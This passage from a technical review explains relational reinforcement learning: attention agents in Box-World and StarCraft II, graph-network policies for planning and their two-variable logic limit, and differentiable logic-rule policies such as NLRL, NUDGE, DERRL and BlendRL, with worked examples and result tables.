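where d is the length of a key vector. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key vector, which is large when the two point the same way. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for an entity is the average of all the value vectors under that entity's weights.

Suppose an image contains a red key, a red lock and a blue lock, and the four numbers in a key vector stand for red, blue, lock and key. (Nobody assigns such meanings in a trained network.) The red key's query is (2,0,2,0), which represents a search for a red lock.

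| Entity | Key vector | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lock | (2,0,2,0) | 8 | 4 | 0.787 |
| Blue lock | (0,2,2,0) | 4 | 2 | 0.107 |
| Red key itself | (2,0,0,2) | 4 | 2 | 0.107 |

If each value vector holds its entity's position, with the red lock at (5,2), the blue lock at (1,7) and the red key at (3,3), the weighted average is about (4.4, 2.6). The red key's output therefore gives the approximate position of the lock it opens. The real agent has two to four "heads", each with its own matrices, so different heads can detect different relations. A small network then processes the result and adds it to the entity's original vector.

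Convolutions can also link distant cells, but only through the cells between them, since each 3×3 layer extends the reach by one cell. The control agent replaced attention with three to six blocks of two such layers, which gives a reach of 6 to 12 cells in a room 12 cells wide. The larger controls therefore have enough reach to link distant cells, but they lack a single function that applies to any pair. They use different weights to link a key to a lock two cells to its left than to a lock five cells up, so the network has to learn the same relation separately for different relative positions.

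A single attention block relates entities two at a time, which isn't always enough. Suppose the agent holds a red key and there are two boxes with red locks. One contains a blue key, and a blue lock guards the goal. The other contains a green key that fits nothing. The first block can link the blue key to the blue lock, so that the blue key's vector includes some information about the goal. The second block can pass that information to the vector of the red lock in front of the blue key. Each further block extends the chain by one step. The blocks share weights, so the network repeats one operation instead of learning a new one for every step. At the end, the agent takes the maximum of each feature over all cells, and fully connected layers turn these maxima into probabilities for the four moves.

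### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed a puzzle, Box-World, that requires chains of this kind. Each level is a 12×12 room of coloured pixels. A single coloured pixel is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. A box is two adjacent pixels. The right pixel is the lock, which a key of the same colour opens, and the left pixel is the content, usually another key. One box contains a gem worth 10 points. Each key works only once. The agent earns 1 point for opening a box on the path to the gem, but opening one on a side branch loses 1 point and ends the level. Levels are randomly generated, so the agent is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

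The training levels had one to four boxes on the path to the gem and up to four side branches, each one box long in one version of the task and three boxes long in the other. Random play solved 2.3% of the one-box levels and none of the four-box levels. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested the trained agents, without further learning, on longer paths and on key-lock pairs that had never been needed to reach the gem during training.

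| Levels | With attention | Convolutional control |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| Path of 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| Path of 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Path of 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Unseen key-lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

These gaps are much larger than any plausible noise. Ten boxes is a smaller leap than it sounds, though, because the agent processes the whole picture again after each move. A longer path therefore means more decisions of the same kind, and each decision only requires enough look-ahead to recognise a side branch. The training results fit this reading, since one attention block was enough when side branches were one box long, but the agent needed more when they were three boxes long. Zambaldi and colleagues report lengthening the path to the gem but not the side branches. Solving 88% of ten-box levels works out at about 99% success per box,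 which is impressive reliability but isn't evidence that the agent can look ten boxes ahead.

The test with unseen pairs is harder than it looks because these pairs did appear during training, but only on side branches, where using them ended the level with a penalty. An agent could learn to avoid those colour combinations and still act correctly on every training level. It would then be relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason the action is right. The control's 13% is what one would expect from an agent that relied on this shortcut, which the attention agent evidently did not.

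The puzzle suits attention unusually well because a key opens the lock of its own colour, and the dot product in attention already measures similarity. The network therefore starts out close to the relation it has to learn.

### Whether attention is the ingredient that matters

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with no attention or relational module on Box-World. Its three convolutional layers keep a memory at every grid position, and the agent runs the stack three times before each move. After 200 million steps it solved about 80% of levels, compared with about 50% for the best ordinary convolutional network and under 10% for the agent of Zambaldi and colleagues. By a billion steps it solved close to 100%. Guez and colleagues also report that several methods ended up near perfect, which suggests that the control's poor result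 in the original experiment was partly specific to that control.

They did not test longer paths or unseen key-lock pairs, so their work does not challenge the most striking Box-World results. They did test transfer in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where an agent trained with four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven. Like stacked attention blocks, their network repeats the same computation several times before acting. This repetition may matter as much as comparing pairs, although a network with nine unrepeated layers reached a similar final score in Sokoban after a slower start.

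Other tests of pairwise comparison have gone less well. *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (2020) turned Box-World into an image-classification task in which a network must tell solvable chains from broken ones. Networks trained on chains of length one and two mostly failed on chains of length three. A relational network did best, but not much better than random guessing. The difference may be largely because the network must classify the whole chain at once, whereas the Box-World agent can proceed one box at a time.

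In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated three-fingered robot to move one of three cubes to a target, then changed the number of cubes. The skill did not transfer with an attention baseline that copies the module of Zambaldi and colleagues, but it transferred without retraining with a simpler network, which applies one learned function to each object paired with the goal, then sums and rescales the results. A version that uses all pairs of objects also worked. All the networks received exact positions from the simulator, so vision can't explain the difference.

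Softmax is a likely cause, because the weight it gives each entity depends on how many others there are. In the example with the red key, adding ten more blue locks would cut the red lock's weight from 0.79 to 0.38, even though the red lock is unchanged. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* gives the same explanation for an attention-based network's poor results on larger planning problems. Box-World largely hides this weakness because its grid has the same number of cells however many boxes it contains.

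The last step, taking the maximum over all cells, can lose relevant information. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, proved that this step preserves the relevant information perfectly only if exactly one entity is relevant and it has the highest value in every feature. The loss tends to grow with each further relevant entity. Brothers replaced the maximum with an average weighted by attention, which did better than the standard methods on several benchmarks, including Box-World.

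### StarCraft II

Box-World was designed to test relational reasoning, so the 2018 paper's second test, on seven StarCraft II mini-games, is more informative about ordinary tasks. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which a player commands many units at once, and researchers use the mini-games as benchmarks. Zambaldi and colleagues trained a larger version of their agent and a convolutional control for 10 billion steps, and averaged the scores over 30 episodes.

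| Mini-game | With attention | Control | Human grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | 177 |
| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 736 | 602 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 4906 | 5055 | 7566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 133 |

The control scored 3% higher than the attention agent in Collect Minerals And Gas, so Zambaldi and colleagues are wrong to say in their summary that the attention agent did equally well or better in every mini-game. The attention agent had a large advantage (22%) only in Defeat Zerglings And Banelings, and the two agents scored within 5% of each other in the other five. Both scored far above earlier agents on most of the mini-games, which Zambaldi and colleagues credit to a better learning algorithm, more tuning and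 longer training, among other things. The control had all of these improvements too.

Zambaldi and colleagues tested transfer by giving five marines to agents that had learned to collect minerals with two. The best training run of the attention agent transferred better than the control, but results varied a lot between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks. The researchers say that more work is needed, and it would be hard to base a general claim about transfer on this result.

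### Graph networks on planning problems

A network that applies attention to image cells has to identify both the entities and their relations. Planning problems supply both, so it is easier to see what a relational network can do when it doesn't also have to handle perception. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025; first presented in 2023) examines whether standard reinforcement learning can find policies that solve every instance of a planning domain, whatever the number of objects.

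The input is the set of ground atoms that are true in the state, plus atoms for the goal. In blocks world, clear(c) records that block c is clear and clear_G(c) that it must be clear at the end. Every object starts with the same blank vector of 64 numbers. In each round, the network processes every true atom. For on(a,b), a small network specific to the predicate "on" takes the vectors of a and b and produces a message for each of them. The network then combines the messages sent to each object and updates that object's vector. After 30 rounds, it adds up the object vectors to estimate V(s), the number of moves left to the goal.

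Because new objects bring new actions, the policy network scores each state that the agent could reach in one move instead of having one output per action. It then turns the scores into probabilities. This requires a list of the possible next states, so people must also supply the rules of the domain.

Training draws a random state from a small problem, tries one move and computes

δ = 1 + γV(s′) − V(s)

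The 1 counts the move just made. If the network's estimate of the moves remaining falls from 8 to 6, δ is about −1 (γ is 0.999). The move turned out better than estimated, so training makes it more likely. A second version of the algorithm uses all possible next states in each update instead of sampling one. Training on longer sequences of moves, as PPO does, made the policies worse.

These are the results for the second version, when the agent always takes the likeliest move that doesn't lead back to an earlier state:

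| Domain | Trained on | Tested on | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, several towers | 4–7 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 100% |
| Gripper (robot carries balls) | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% |
| Miconic (lift with passengers) | up to 8 floors | up to 59 floors | 100% |
| Visitall (visit cells of a grid) | up to 9 cells | up to 100 cells | 100% |
| Reward (collect items in a maze) | grids up to 10 wide | grids 15–25 wide | 80% |
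| Grid (keys and locked doors) | small instances | larger instances | 79% |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 68% |
| Logistics (trucks and planes) | small instances | larger instances | 36% |

The policy also scored 100% in two further domains, single-tower blocks and a delivery task. A network with no readable rule can thus generalise to much larger problems, as Rivlin and colleagues had found earlier with a similar design. In Logistics, even the eight problems the policy solved took it 7,981 moves where 125 would have been enough, which suggests that it mostly wandered until it happened to reach the goal.

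Ståhlberg and colleagues looked for the causes of the failures instead of trying another learning algorithm. In Spanner, training sampled too few dead ends. In Reward, the nearest item was sometimes too far away for 30 rounds of message passing to reach. The deeper problems in Grid and Logistics concern what the network can represent and what it is trained to do.

### What two variables cannot express

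Networks of this kind can only compute properties that are definable in C₂, first-order logic with two variables and counting. Counting allows statements such as "at least three blocks are on the table". The restriction to two variables is the serious one. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* gives the example of keys and locks that have shapes, where a key k opens a lock l if some shape s belongs to both:

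∃s [ KEY(k,s) ∧ LOCK(l,s) ]

The formula has to keep track of k, l and s at the same time, which makes three variables.

Reusing names helps only in some cases. In Logistics, the agent needs to know whether a package is already in its destination city, because then a truck can deliver it without a flight. If x is the package and y is its location, the only way to name the city is to reuse x, which then no longer refers to the package. The formula can still express that the city contains the destination of some package, but not that this is the same package.

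The network has the same limitation. For example, two cities might each have an airport, a depot, a truck and a plane, with both vehicles and one package at the airport. In one state, each package is bound for the depot in its own city, and in another, each is bound for the depot in the other city. In both states, every package is at an airport and bound for a depot, every depot is the destination of one package, and every city has one airport and one depot. Messages pass only between objects that share an atom, so all objects end up with the same vectors in both states. The network therefore estimates the same number of remaining moves for both, although only the second state requires flights.

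Ståhlberg and colleagues fixed this by hand, adding an atom that records whether a package is in the correct city. The share of Logistics problems solved rose from 36% to 91%. However, the extra atom is human knowledge about what matters in Logistics, much like the predicate above(X,Y) in the early blocks-world experiments.

*Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* offers an automatic remedy. It gives every pair of objects its own vector and lets pairs such as (a,b) and (b,c) send messages to (a,c). Handling all triples would take too much computation (50 objects make 125,000), so the method only combines pairs whose objects already appear together in some atom. Success rose from 50% to 100% on the paper's Logistics problems but fell from 100% to 61% in Gripper, probably because the extra messages slowed training. These networks learned from precomputed optimal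 values rather than by trial and error, so the gains may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning.

Whether the limit matters can depend on how the problem is described. In a task where a robot has to visit the cells of a grid, the plain network solved 82% of problems when each cell was an object, and 25% when the objects were x and y coordinates and each cell was a pair of them. Box-World similarly benefits from making colour part of each cell's vector, because comparing two cells is then enough to match a key with a lock. If each colour were a separate object, matching would involve three things, as with the shapes.

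Writing the policy in symbols doesn't remove the limit. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, learn rules that a person can read and prove correct, but the rules use features from a logic with the same restriction. Their method found policies for 20 of 34 planning domains. In 11 of the other 14, it failed because the features could not express what was needed.

### Optimal policies and general ones

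The other cause of failure is the objective, since Ståhlberg and colleagues train the network to minimise the number of moves. In Logistics and Grid, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no compact policy can be both optimal and general unless there is an efficient method that nobody has found. Simple general policies exist, such as delivering the packages one at a time, but they waste moves. On small training problems the network can find the optimal solution, and training rewards it for doing so even if its method doesn't extend to larger problems. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) had already reported that methods aiming at optimal values generalise less well in such domains.

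Ståhlberg and colleagues therefore changed the training objective in Logistics, so that the agent maximised the probability of reaching the goal without looping, regardless of plan length. Together with the extra atom, this raised the success rate to 100%. Plans were only about 11% longer than the shortest ones, compared with four and a half times as long with the extra atom alone. Plans got shorter even though training no longer rewarded shortness, because a policy that makes steady progress on large problems does better than one that is optimal on small problems but performs poorly on others.

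The conflict doesn't always occur. Finding shortest plans in blocks world is also NP-hard, yet the learned policies solved every problem there, which Ståhlberg and colleagues call surprising. The policies' plans were within 1% of the shortest length wherever the researchers could compute it.

### What the attention maps show

Zambaldi and colleagues supported their claim about interpretability by visualizing the attention weights. For objects on the path to the gem in one Box-World level, they drew arrows to the entities each object attended to. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, the keys attended mostly to the agent's position, which may help with navigation.

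The first pattern could have come from matching colours, since a key and its lock have the same pixel values. Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with inputs that gave each colour an arbitrary code, so that a key no longer resembled its lock. The network still gave weight to the matching lock when processing a key, and to the matching key when processing a lock. This is decent evidence that it had learned which keys go with which locks, without anyone defining a predicate for that relation.

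The arrows are much weaker evidence about why the agent makes a particular move. Those from a red key lead to every red lock, including the one on a side branch, so they show the options but not how the agent chooses between them, which is the difficult part of Box-World. That choice depends on later blocks, the maximum over all cells and several fully connected layers, which the pictures don't show. From the second block on, each cell's vector also contains information from other cells, so an arrow to a lock need not mean that the lock itself matters.

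Attention weights also don't show what information passes between objects. In the example with the red key, the output pointed towards the red lock because the value vectors held positions. If all three value vectors were identical, the weights would stay at 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107 and the picture would look the same, but the output would contain nothing about the lock. A direct test would cut the link between a key and its lock and check whether the agent's moves change. Zambaldi and colleagues did not do this, and the misleading importance maps in Pong are a reason to do it. Their transfer results are better evidence than the weights that the agent uses the relation, because an agent that ignored it could hardly solve 97% of levels with unseen pairs.

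The attention maps also do not make the policy simulatable. With one cell per pixel, a single head in a single block produces about 20,000 weights, and the maps show only a handful of them.

Researchers have since extracted more specific information from an agent without attention. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a Sokoban agent of the type Guez and colleagues introduced, and decoded from its memory the direction in which it plans to push a box off each square. Such a plan is a prediction about behaviour, unlike an arrow between a key and a lock, so anyone can compare it with the moves the agent then makes.

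## Policies made of logical rules

A policy made of logical rules needs no decoding, whereas decoding a plan from a network's memory takes specialist work, and researchers find only what they thought to look for. But true-or-false rules give no gradient, which is also what kept early relational learners away from images. In 2018, Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette published a way around this problem for learning rules from labelled examples. Their method, differentiable inductive logic programming, allows a fact to be partly true and a rule to be partly in force.

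### Forward chaining with partial truth

Forward chaining means applying every rule to the known facts, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating. The differentiable version gives each ground atom a truth value between 0 and 1 and each candidate rule a trainable weight. One common form of it works like this in each round:

1. Multiply the truth values of the atoms in a rule's body. The product stands for "and".
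2. If the rule fits several combinations of objects, such as one player and three ladders, combine their products with a smooth "or", given below.
3. Multiply each rule's result by its weight, and add up the candidates that compete for the same place in the policy. A softmax produces these weights, so they add up to 1.
4. Combine the sum with the value the head atom already had, again with the smooth "or".

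soft-or(x₁, …, xₙ) = τ · log( exp(x₁/τ) + ⋯ + exp(xₙ/τ) )

With a small τ, the result is close to the largest x. The designer sets the number of rounds in advance. After the last round, the program converts the values of the action atoms into probabilities. Every operation is smooth, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can compute how each weight affects the probability of each action.

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, give a small example from Kangaroo. The player is probably on the same floor as a ladder (0.9), probably to the left of it (0.8) and probably not on it (0.3). There are two rules:

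up ← on_ladder(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)

right ← left_of(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)

The bodies have the values 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If both rules have a weight of 0.5, "up" has the value 0.135 and "right" 0.36. For simplicity, this example assumes that training can change each weight separately.

There is more than one way to turn these values into probabilities. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, who brought the method into reinforcement learning, add up the values of all actions. If the sum σ is at least 1, they divide each value by σ. If it is less, they share out the remainder equally:

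p(a) = value(a) + (1 − σ)/(number of actions)

Here σ is 0.495, so the probability of going right is 0.36 + 0.2525, or about 0.61. Suppose the agent goes right and the return is 1 higher than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, the policy gradient raises the weight of the "right" rule to about 0.56 and lowers the other rule's weight to about 0.48. The probability of going right in this situation rises to about 0.64.

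Sharing out the remainder helps keep the policy readable. If the program instead divided each value by the sum, values of 0.02 and 0.0001 would make the better action 99.5% likely, and the agent could act confidently on rules with tiny weights. Under Jiang and Luo's formula, those values leave the choice close to 50:50, so the agent can only become decisive by pushing the weights of good rules towards 1. They report that dividing by the sum led to "tricky policies" in practice.

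### Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

Jiang and Luo's agent, NLRL, gets its candidate rules from templates. A template sets how many arguments the head predicate takes, how many extra variables the body may contain, and whether the body may use invented predicates, which start without any meaning and which the agent defines through further rules. The program generates every two-atom body that fits the template, and the agent learns which ones to use during training. Jiang and Luo used the same templates for invented predicates in every task and suggest finding the templates for actions by exhaustive search.

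They tested NLRL on three tasks with four blocks: unstacking a tower, stacking scattered blocks, and putting block a on block b. In a fourth task, cliff-walking, the agent crosses a 5×5 grid from one bottom corner to the other without stepping on the cliff squares between them. A windy version pushes the agent down 10% of the time. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.02 per step, and always starts from the same state during training. The baseline was a fully connected network with two small hidden layers. These are average returns over 500 runs:

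| Task | Start or size | NLRL | Network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack | As in training | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | Two towers | 0.958 | −0.852 | 0.960 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack | As in training | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| | 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| a on b | As in training | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| | Middle blocks swapped | 0.914 | −0.980 | 0.920 |
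| | 7 blocks | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |
| Cliff | As in training | 0.862 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| | Start at top left | 0.749 | −0.980 | 0.840 |
| | 7×7 grid | 0.824 | −1.122 | 0.840 |
| Windy cliff | As in training | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| | Start at top left | 0.726 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| | 7×7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The network memorised one route and usually failed on anything else, while the rules kept working with almost twice as many blocks. However, the comparison favours the rules because the two policies differed in their input as well as their form. In the block tasks, the network's input recorded which block was in which position, with room for seven blocks, but its weights for blocks five to seven were untrained because it had never received a signal for them. NLRL received facts such as on(a,b) and top(b), and its rules don't name specific blocks.

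On the windy cliff, the network did better than NLRL from all three new starting positions and reached nearly the best possible return from the top corners, but it still failed on larger grids. The wind and the detours it caused probably took the network through more of the grid during training. More varied training may therefore be enough to cope with new starting states, while a change of grid size seems to need a representation that carries over to the new size.

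#### Reading the learned rules

For stacking, NLRL learned five rules, shown here with their weights:

0.964: pred1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), top(Y)

0.970: pred2(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)

0.960: pred3(X) ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)

0.923: pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)

0.903: move(X,Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)

The policy needs three rounds of forward chaining. The first derives pred1 and pred2, the second uses them to derive pred3 and pred4, and the third derives the move. A reader can work out from the definitions that pred3 picks out the top of a tower at least two blocks high and pred4 picks out a single block on the floor, so the agent moves single blocks onto an existing tower. Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation for pred1, which combines the unrelated facts that X rests on something and that Y is clear.

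The rules also reveal a flaw. When every block is on the floor, as at the start of each training episode, there is no tower, so no rule applies and the agent moves at random. Of the 25 possible actions, 12 put one block on another, so the agent needs about two tries on average. The wasted try lowers the agent's return by about 0.02, which explains most of the gap between its 0.910 and the best possible 0.940.

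In cliff-walking, one rule moves the agent right whenever it is above the bottom row, and two overlapping rules, with weights 0.561 and 0.411, move it down in the last column. In that column, "right" and "down" therefore have almost equal values, and about half of the agent's moves run into the wall. This wastes about one move from the training start. From the top right corner, four moves are enough, but the average return of 0.809 corresponds to nearly ten moves. Jiang and Luo identified the cause from the rules, which is an advantage over a network whose failures have to be discovered by testing.

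### The growth in candidate rules

Generating every possible rule works for blocks worlds and small grids. In the blocks world of Hazra and De Raedt, four predicates and three variables make 24 atoms. These can form 276 bodies of two atoms, 2,024 of three and 10,626 of four, and each added predicate increases all three numbers. Limiting bodies to two atoms keeps the list of rules short, but the agent then has to build longer conditions from invented predicates such as pred1.

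#### A trained network guides the search

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, use an ordinary neural agent to decide which rules are worth considering. Their system, NUDGE, starts from very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy". It extends each one by a single atom in every possible way, keeps the best k versions and repeats. Each rule R gets a score for how well it agrees with the trained network over a set of recorded states:

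score(R) = (1/N) · Σₛ π_network(s) · π_R(s)

The dot product is large when the rule and the network favour the same actions. Dividing by N, which measures how often the rule's body holds, stops vague rules from scoring highest just because they always apply. Suppose the network jumps with probability 0.9 in two states where an enemy is close, and with probability 0.05 in eight other states. Counting only the jumps, "always jump" scores (1.8 + 0.4)/10 = 0.22, whereas "jump if an enemy is close" scores 1.8/2 = 0.9.

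After the search, NUDGE trains the rule weights on reward. Its smallest version used 5, 6 and 8 rules in three test games. A version that accepted rules without the neural agent's guidance used 5, 30 and 40 rules and performed worse in all three. The method needs a neural agent that already plays well. If that agent never chooses some action, the search for rules about that action is random. Rules that match the agent's mistakes can also score well in the search, and training on reward can only adjust the weights of rules that the search kept.

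Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE's transfer with that of a PPO agent that also received lists of objects, which made it a fairer baseline than Jiang and Luo's. In Loot, where the player opens chests with keys of the same colour, they changed the colours. NUDGE scored 5.63, about as much as in the original game, and PPO scored 0.83, close to random play. In GetOut, where the player fetches a key and avoids an enemy on the way to a door, they enlarged the world and raised the number of enemies to five. NUDGE scored 3.60 and PPO scored −20.88.

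They also count a third result as adaptation. In 3Fishes the player eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones, and in the changed version colour matters instead of size. The researchers replaced the atom for "is bigger" in NUDGE's rules with one for "same colour", and NUDGE then scored 3.26, against −0.37 for PPO. Nobody can make such an edit in a neural network, so the result is a good argument for readable policies, but it is weak evidence of transfer because a person solved the new part of the task. On a harder version of Loot with an exit to reach, NUDGE's lead was small, at 9.2 against 8.4 with a spread of 2 to 3 points.

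#### Weights on atoms

Hazra and De Raedt's agent, DERRL, learns the probability that each atom belongs in a rule's body instead of listing the rules. The number of weights therefore grows with the number of atoms, not the number of combinations. By their count, NLRL needs 276 weights in the example above, one for each pair, while DERRL needs 48.

DERRL samples a rule body from these probabilities and evaluates it with a stricter "and". For a body of n atoms, it adds the probabilities of the atoms that are true in the current state, subtracts n − 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. If three atoms each have probability 0.9 and all are true, the value is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7. If one is false, 1.8 − 2 is negative, so the value is 0.

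Many of the possible rule bodies make no sense, such as one that requires X to be on Y and Y to be on X. Hazra and De Raedt specify by hand which atoms must not appear together, and training adds a penalty equal to the product of those atoms' probabilities. If two such atoms have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the penalty is 0.56, and it falls to zero if either probability does. In the two domains where they left out these constraints, DERRL learned more slowly, and its rules contained redundant atoms.

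They compared DERRL with NLRL, a graph network and a fully connected network. In Countdown, one of the tasks, the agent adds or subtracts numbers to reach a target. These are some of the average rewards:

| Test | DERRL | NLRL | Graph network | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, as in training | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Blocks, new arrangement | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Blocks, more blocks | 0.92 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
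| Blocks, new goal | 0.96 | 0.45 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Keys and doors, as in training | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Keys and doors, more of them | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Countdown, new starting numbers | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The graph network's near-random scores with more blocks are surprising, because graph networks in the planning experiments generalized from a few blocks to far more. Training may explain the difference. Hazra and De Raedt trained with three blocks and a single goal, a on b, so a network could succeed by learning to put the block named a on the block named b. DERRL's rules can't contain names and can only refer to whichever blocks the goal mentions, which works for any goal. Rules of this kind seem to need much less variety in training, although the Countdown result shows that graph networks sometimes manage with little variety too.

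The cause of NLRL's poor scores is visible in its rules. One rule moves X onto Y if X is clear and the goal is X on Y, but it does not require Y to be clear, so it fails when b lies underneath a. Jiang and Luo's tests could not have exposed this kind of error, because all their starting towers for this task had a at the bottom. By the time a had been unstacked, b was already clear.

DERRL also ran about ten times faster per episode than NLRL, but the user must set the maximum number of rules per action. Hazra and De Raedt leave learning the number of rules and handling raw sensory input to future work.

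#### Other ways to save memory

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, put the weights on predicates instead of rules and report much better scaling, especially after training. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the agent to chains of relations. They store each relation as a table with a 1 for every pair of objects that it links. Multiplying the table for "on" by itself, for example, gives the pairs in which one block is two places above another. An attention network selects which tables to multiply, up to four at a time. This method saves memory because the program never stores the full list of rules. But another neural network turns the chains into action values, so the extracted chains are only part of the policy.

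Even a short list of rules can fill a computer's memory, because the program has to apply each rule to every combination of objects. NUDGE's method needs memory proportional to the number of these applied rules times the number of ground atoms. Shindo and colleagues store only the links between each applied rule and its own atoms, so memory grows with the sum of the two numbers. In Seaquest, this let them train on more than 500 parallel games on one graphics card, while the older method could run at most 100.

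### What the rule weights hide

During training, every place in the policy holds a weighted mixture of candidate rules, and the mixture may never settle on one. NUDGE's policy for GetOut has five places and ten candidate rules. The rule that sends the player right towards the key has a weight of 0.291 in its place, which leaves 0.709 for other candidates. Delfosse and colleagues print only the strongest rule in each place, so their list summarises the policy and leaves out the rest of each mixture.

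Delfosse and colleagues also tested NUDGE's rules with every weight set to 1. In Loot, this agent scored 0.51, no better than random play at 0.57, whereas the same rules with their learned weights scored 5.66. The result supports their argument for trainable weights. It also means that someone who reads the rules but ignores the weights can be badly wrong about how the agent plays.

The names of action predicates can also mislead. Delfosse and colleagues chose names such as right_to_key to help readers. Two of their rules for 3Fishes have identical bodies, which require a bigger fish to the left of the player. One is called down_to_dodge (weight 0.445) and the other up_to_eat (weight 0.601), although a player who tries to eat a bigger fish loses. Both rules may help the player get out of the way, but the name up_to_eat describes the wrong purpose.

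NUDGE can shorten its list of rules after training by dropping those with low weights. Jiang and Luo's way of computing probabilities pushes the weights towards 1 during training. This mostly succeeded, but the two overlapping "down" rules in cliff-walking still shared their weight almost equally. The split did little harm because the two rules mean nearly the same thing.

### Who supplies the predicates

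Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its language has enough predicates. For GetOut they supplied six: an object's type, whether two objects are close, whether one is left or right of the other, and whether the player has or lacks the key. These predicates already encode much of the solution. NLRL depends less on supplied predicates because it invents its own. Delfosse and colleagues object that invented predicates make a policy hard to interpret, and Jiang and Luo's pred1 supports this objection, but they still name automatic predicate discovery as future work for NUDGE.

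BlendRL, an agent developed by Shindo and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-4o to write its rules. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and its objects and produces a list of predicates, a set of rules, and a short Python function that computes the truth value of each predicate. Shindo and colleagues say that this removes the need for an expert to write the rules. GRAIL, which came later, learns the meanings of such predicates during play.

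Their prompts show that a person still supplies the strategy. The prompt for Kangaroo contains English instructions for when to go up, left and right, and GPT-4o translates them into logical notation. When GPT-4o also received three examples of rules in correct notation but with bad strategies, it produced the right rules in all ten trials for every game. With one such example, it succeeded in nine of ten trials in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong but in only one of ten in Seaquest. With none, it always failed, often because of formatting errors. The examples thus taught the notation, as Shindo and colleagues conclude, and the strategy came from the instructions. Writing instructions in English is much easier than writing logic, but it gives the agent just as much prior knowledge.

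### A network for fast reactions

Rules about ladders and divers do not tell an agent exactly when to punch a monkey. Shindo and colleagues argue that such fine movements are difficult, perhaps impossible, to encode as rules. BlendRL therefore combines two policies. A convolutional network works from the pixels x, a logical policy works from the object list z, and the agent draws its action from a mixture:

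π = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z)

The weight β depends on the state. In Kangaroo, blending rules raise it when a monkey or a coconut is close and lower it when nothing is around. With a monkey near and β at 0.8, suppose the network assigns probability 0.7 to "punch" and 0.1 to "up", while the rules assign 0 to "punch" and 0.9 to "up". The mixture then assigns 0.56 to "punch" and 0.26 to "up". Training adjusts the network, the action rules and the blending rules together. An extra term, −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β), is largest at β = 0.5 and discourages the agent from relying on only one policy.

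These are the game scores:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| DQN on pixels | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| NUDGE | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| SCoBots | 4,050 | 2,411 | 427 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |

BlendRL performs far better than the other agents in all three games. Shindo and colleagues explain that in Seaquest, the pixel agent learned to shoot sharks but never went up for oxygen, because surfacing without a diver reduces the reward. BlendRL used its rules to decide when to surface.

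The table is weaker evidence about the limits of rules. Shindo and colleagues left shooting, punching and jumping out of the prompts that produced the rules, to test whether the network could fill the gaps, and they gave the same rules to NUDGE. NUDGE scored 64 in Seaquest, as one would expect when the submarine has no rule for firing its weapon, so the score doesn't show that such a rule would fail. SCoBots, which also work from relations between objects, scored 2,411 in the same game.

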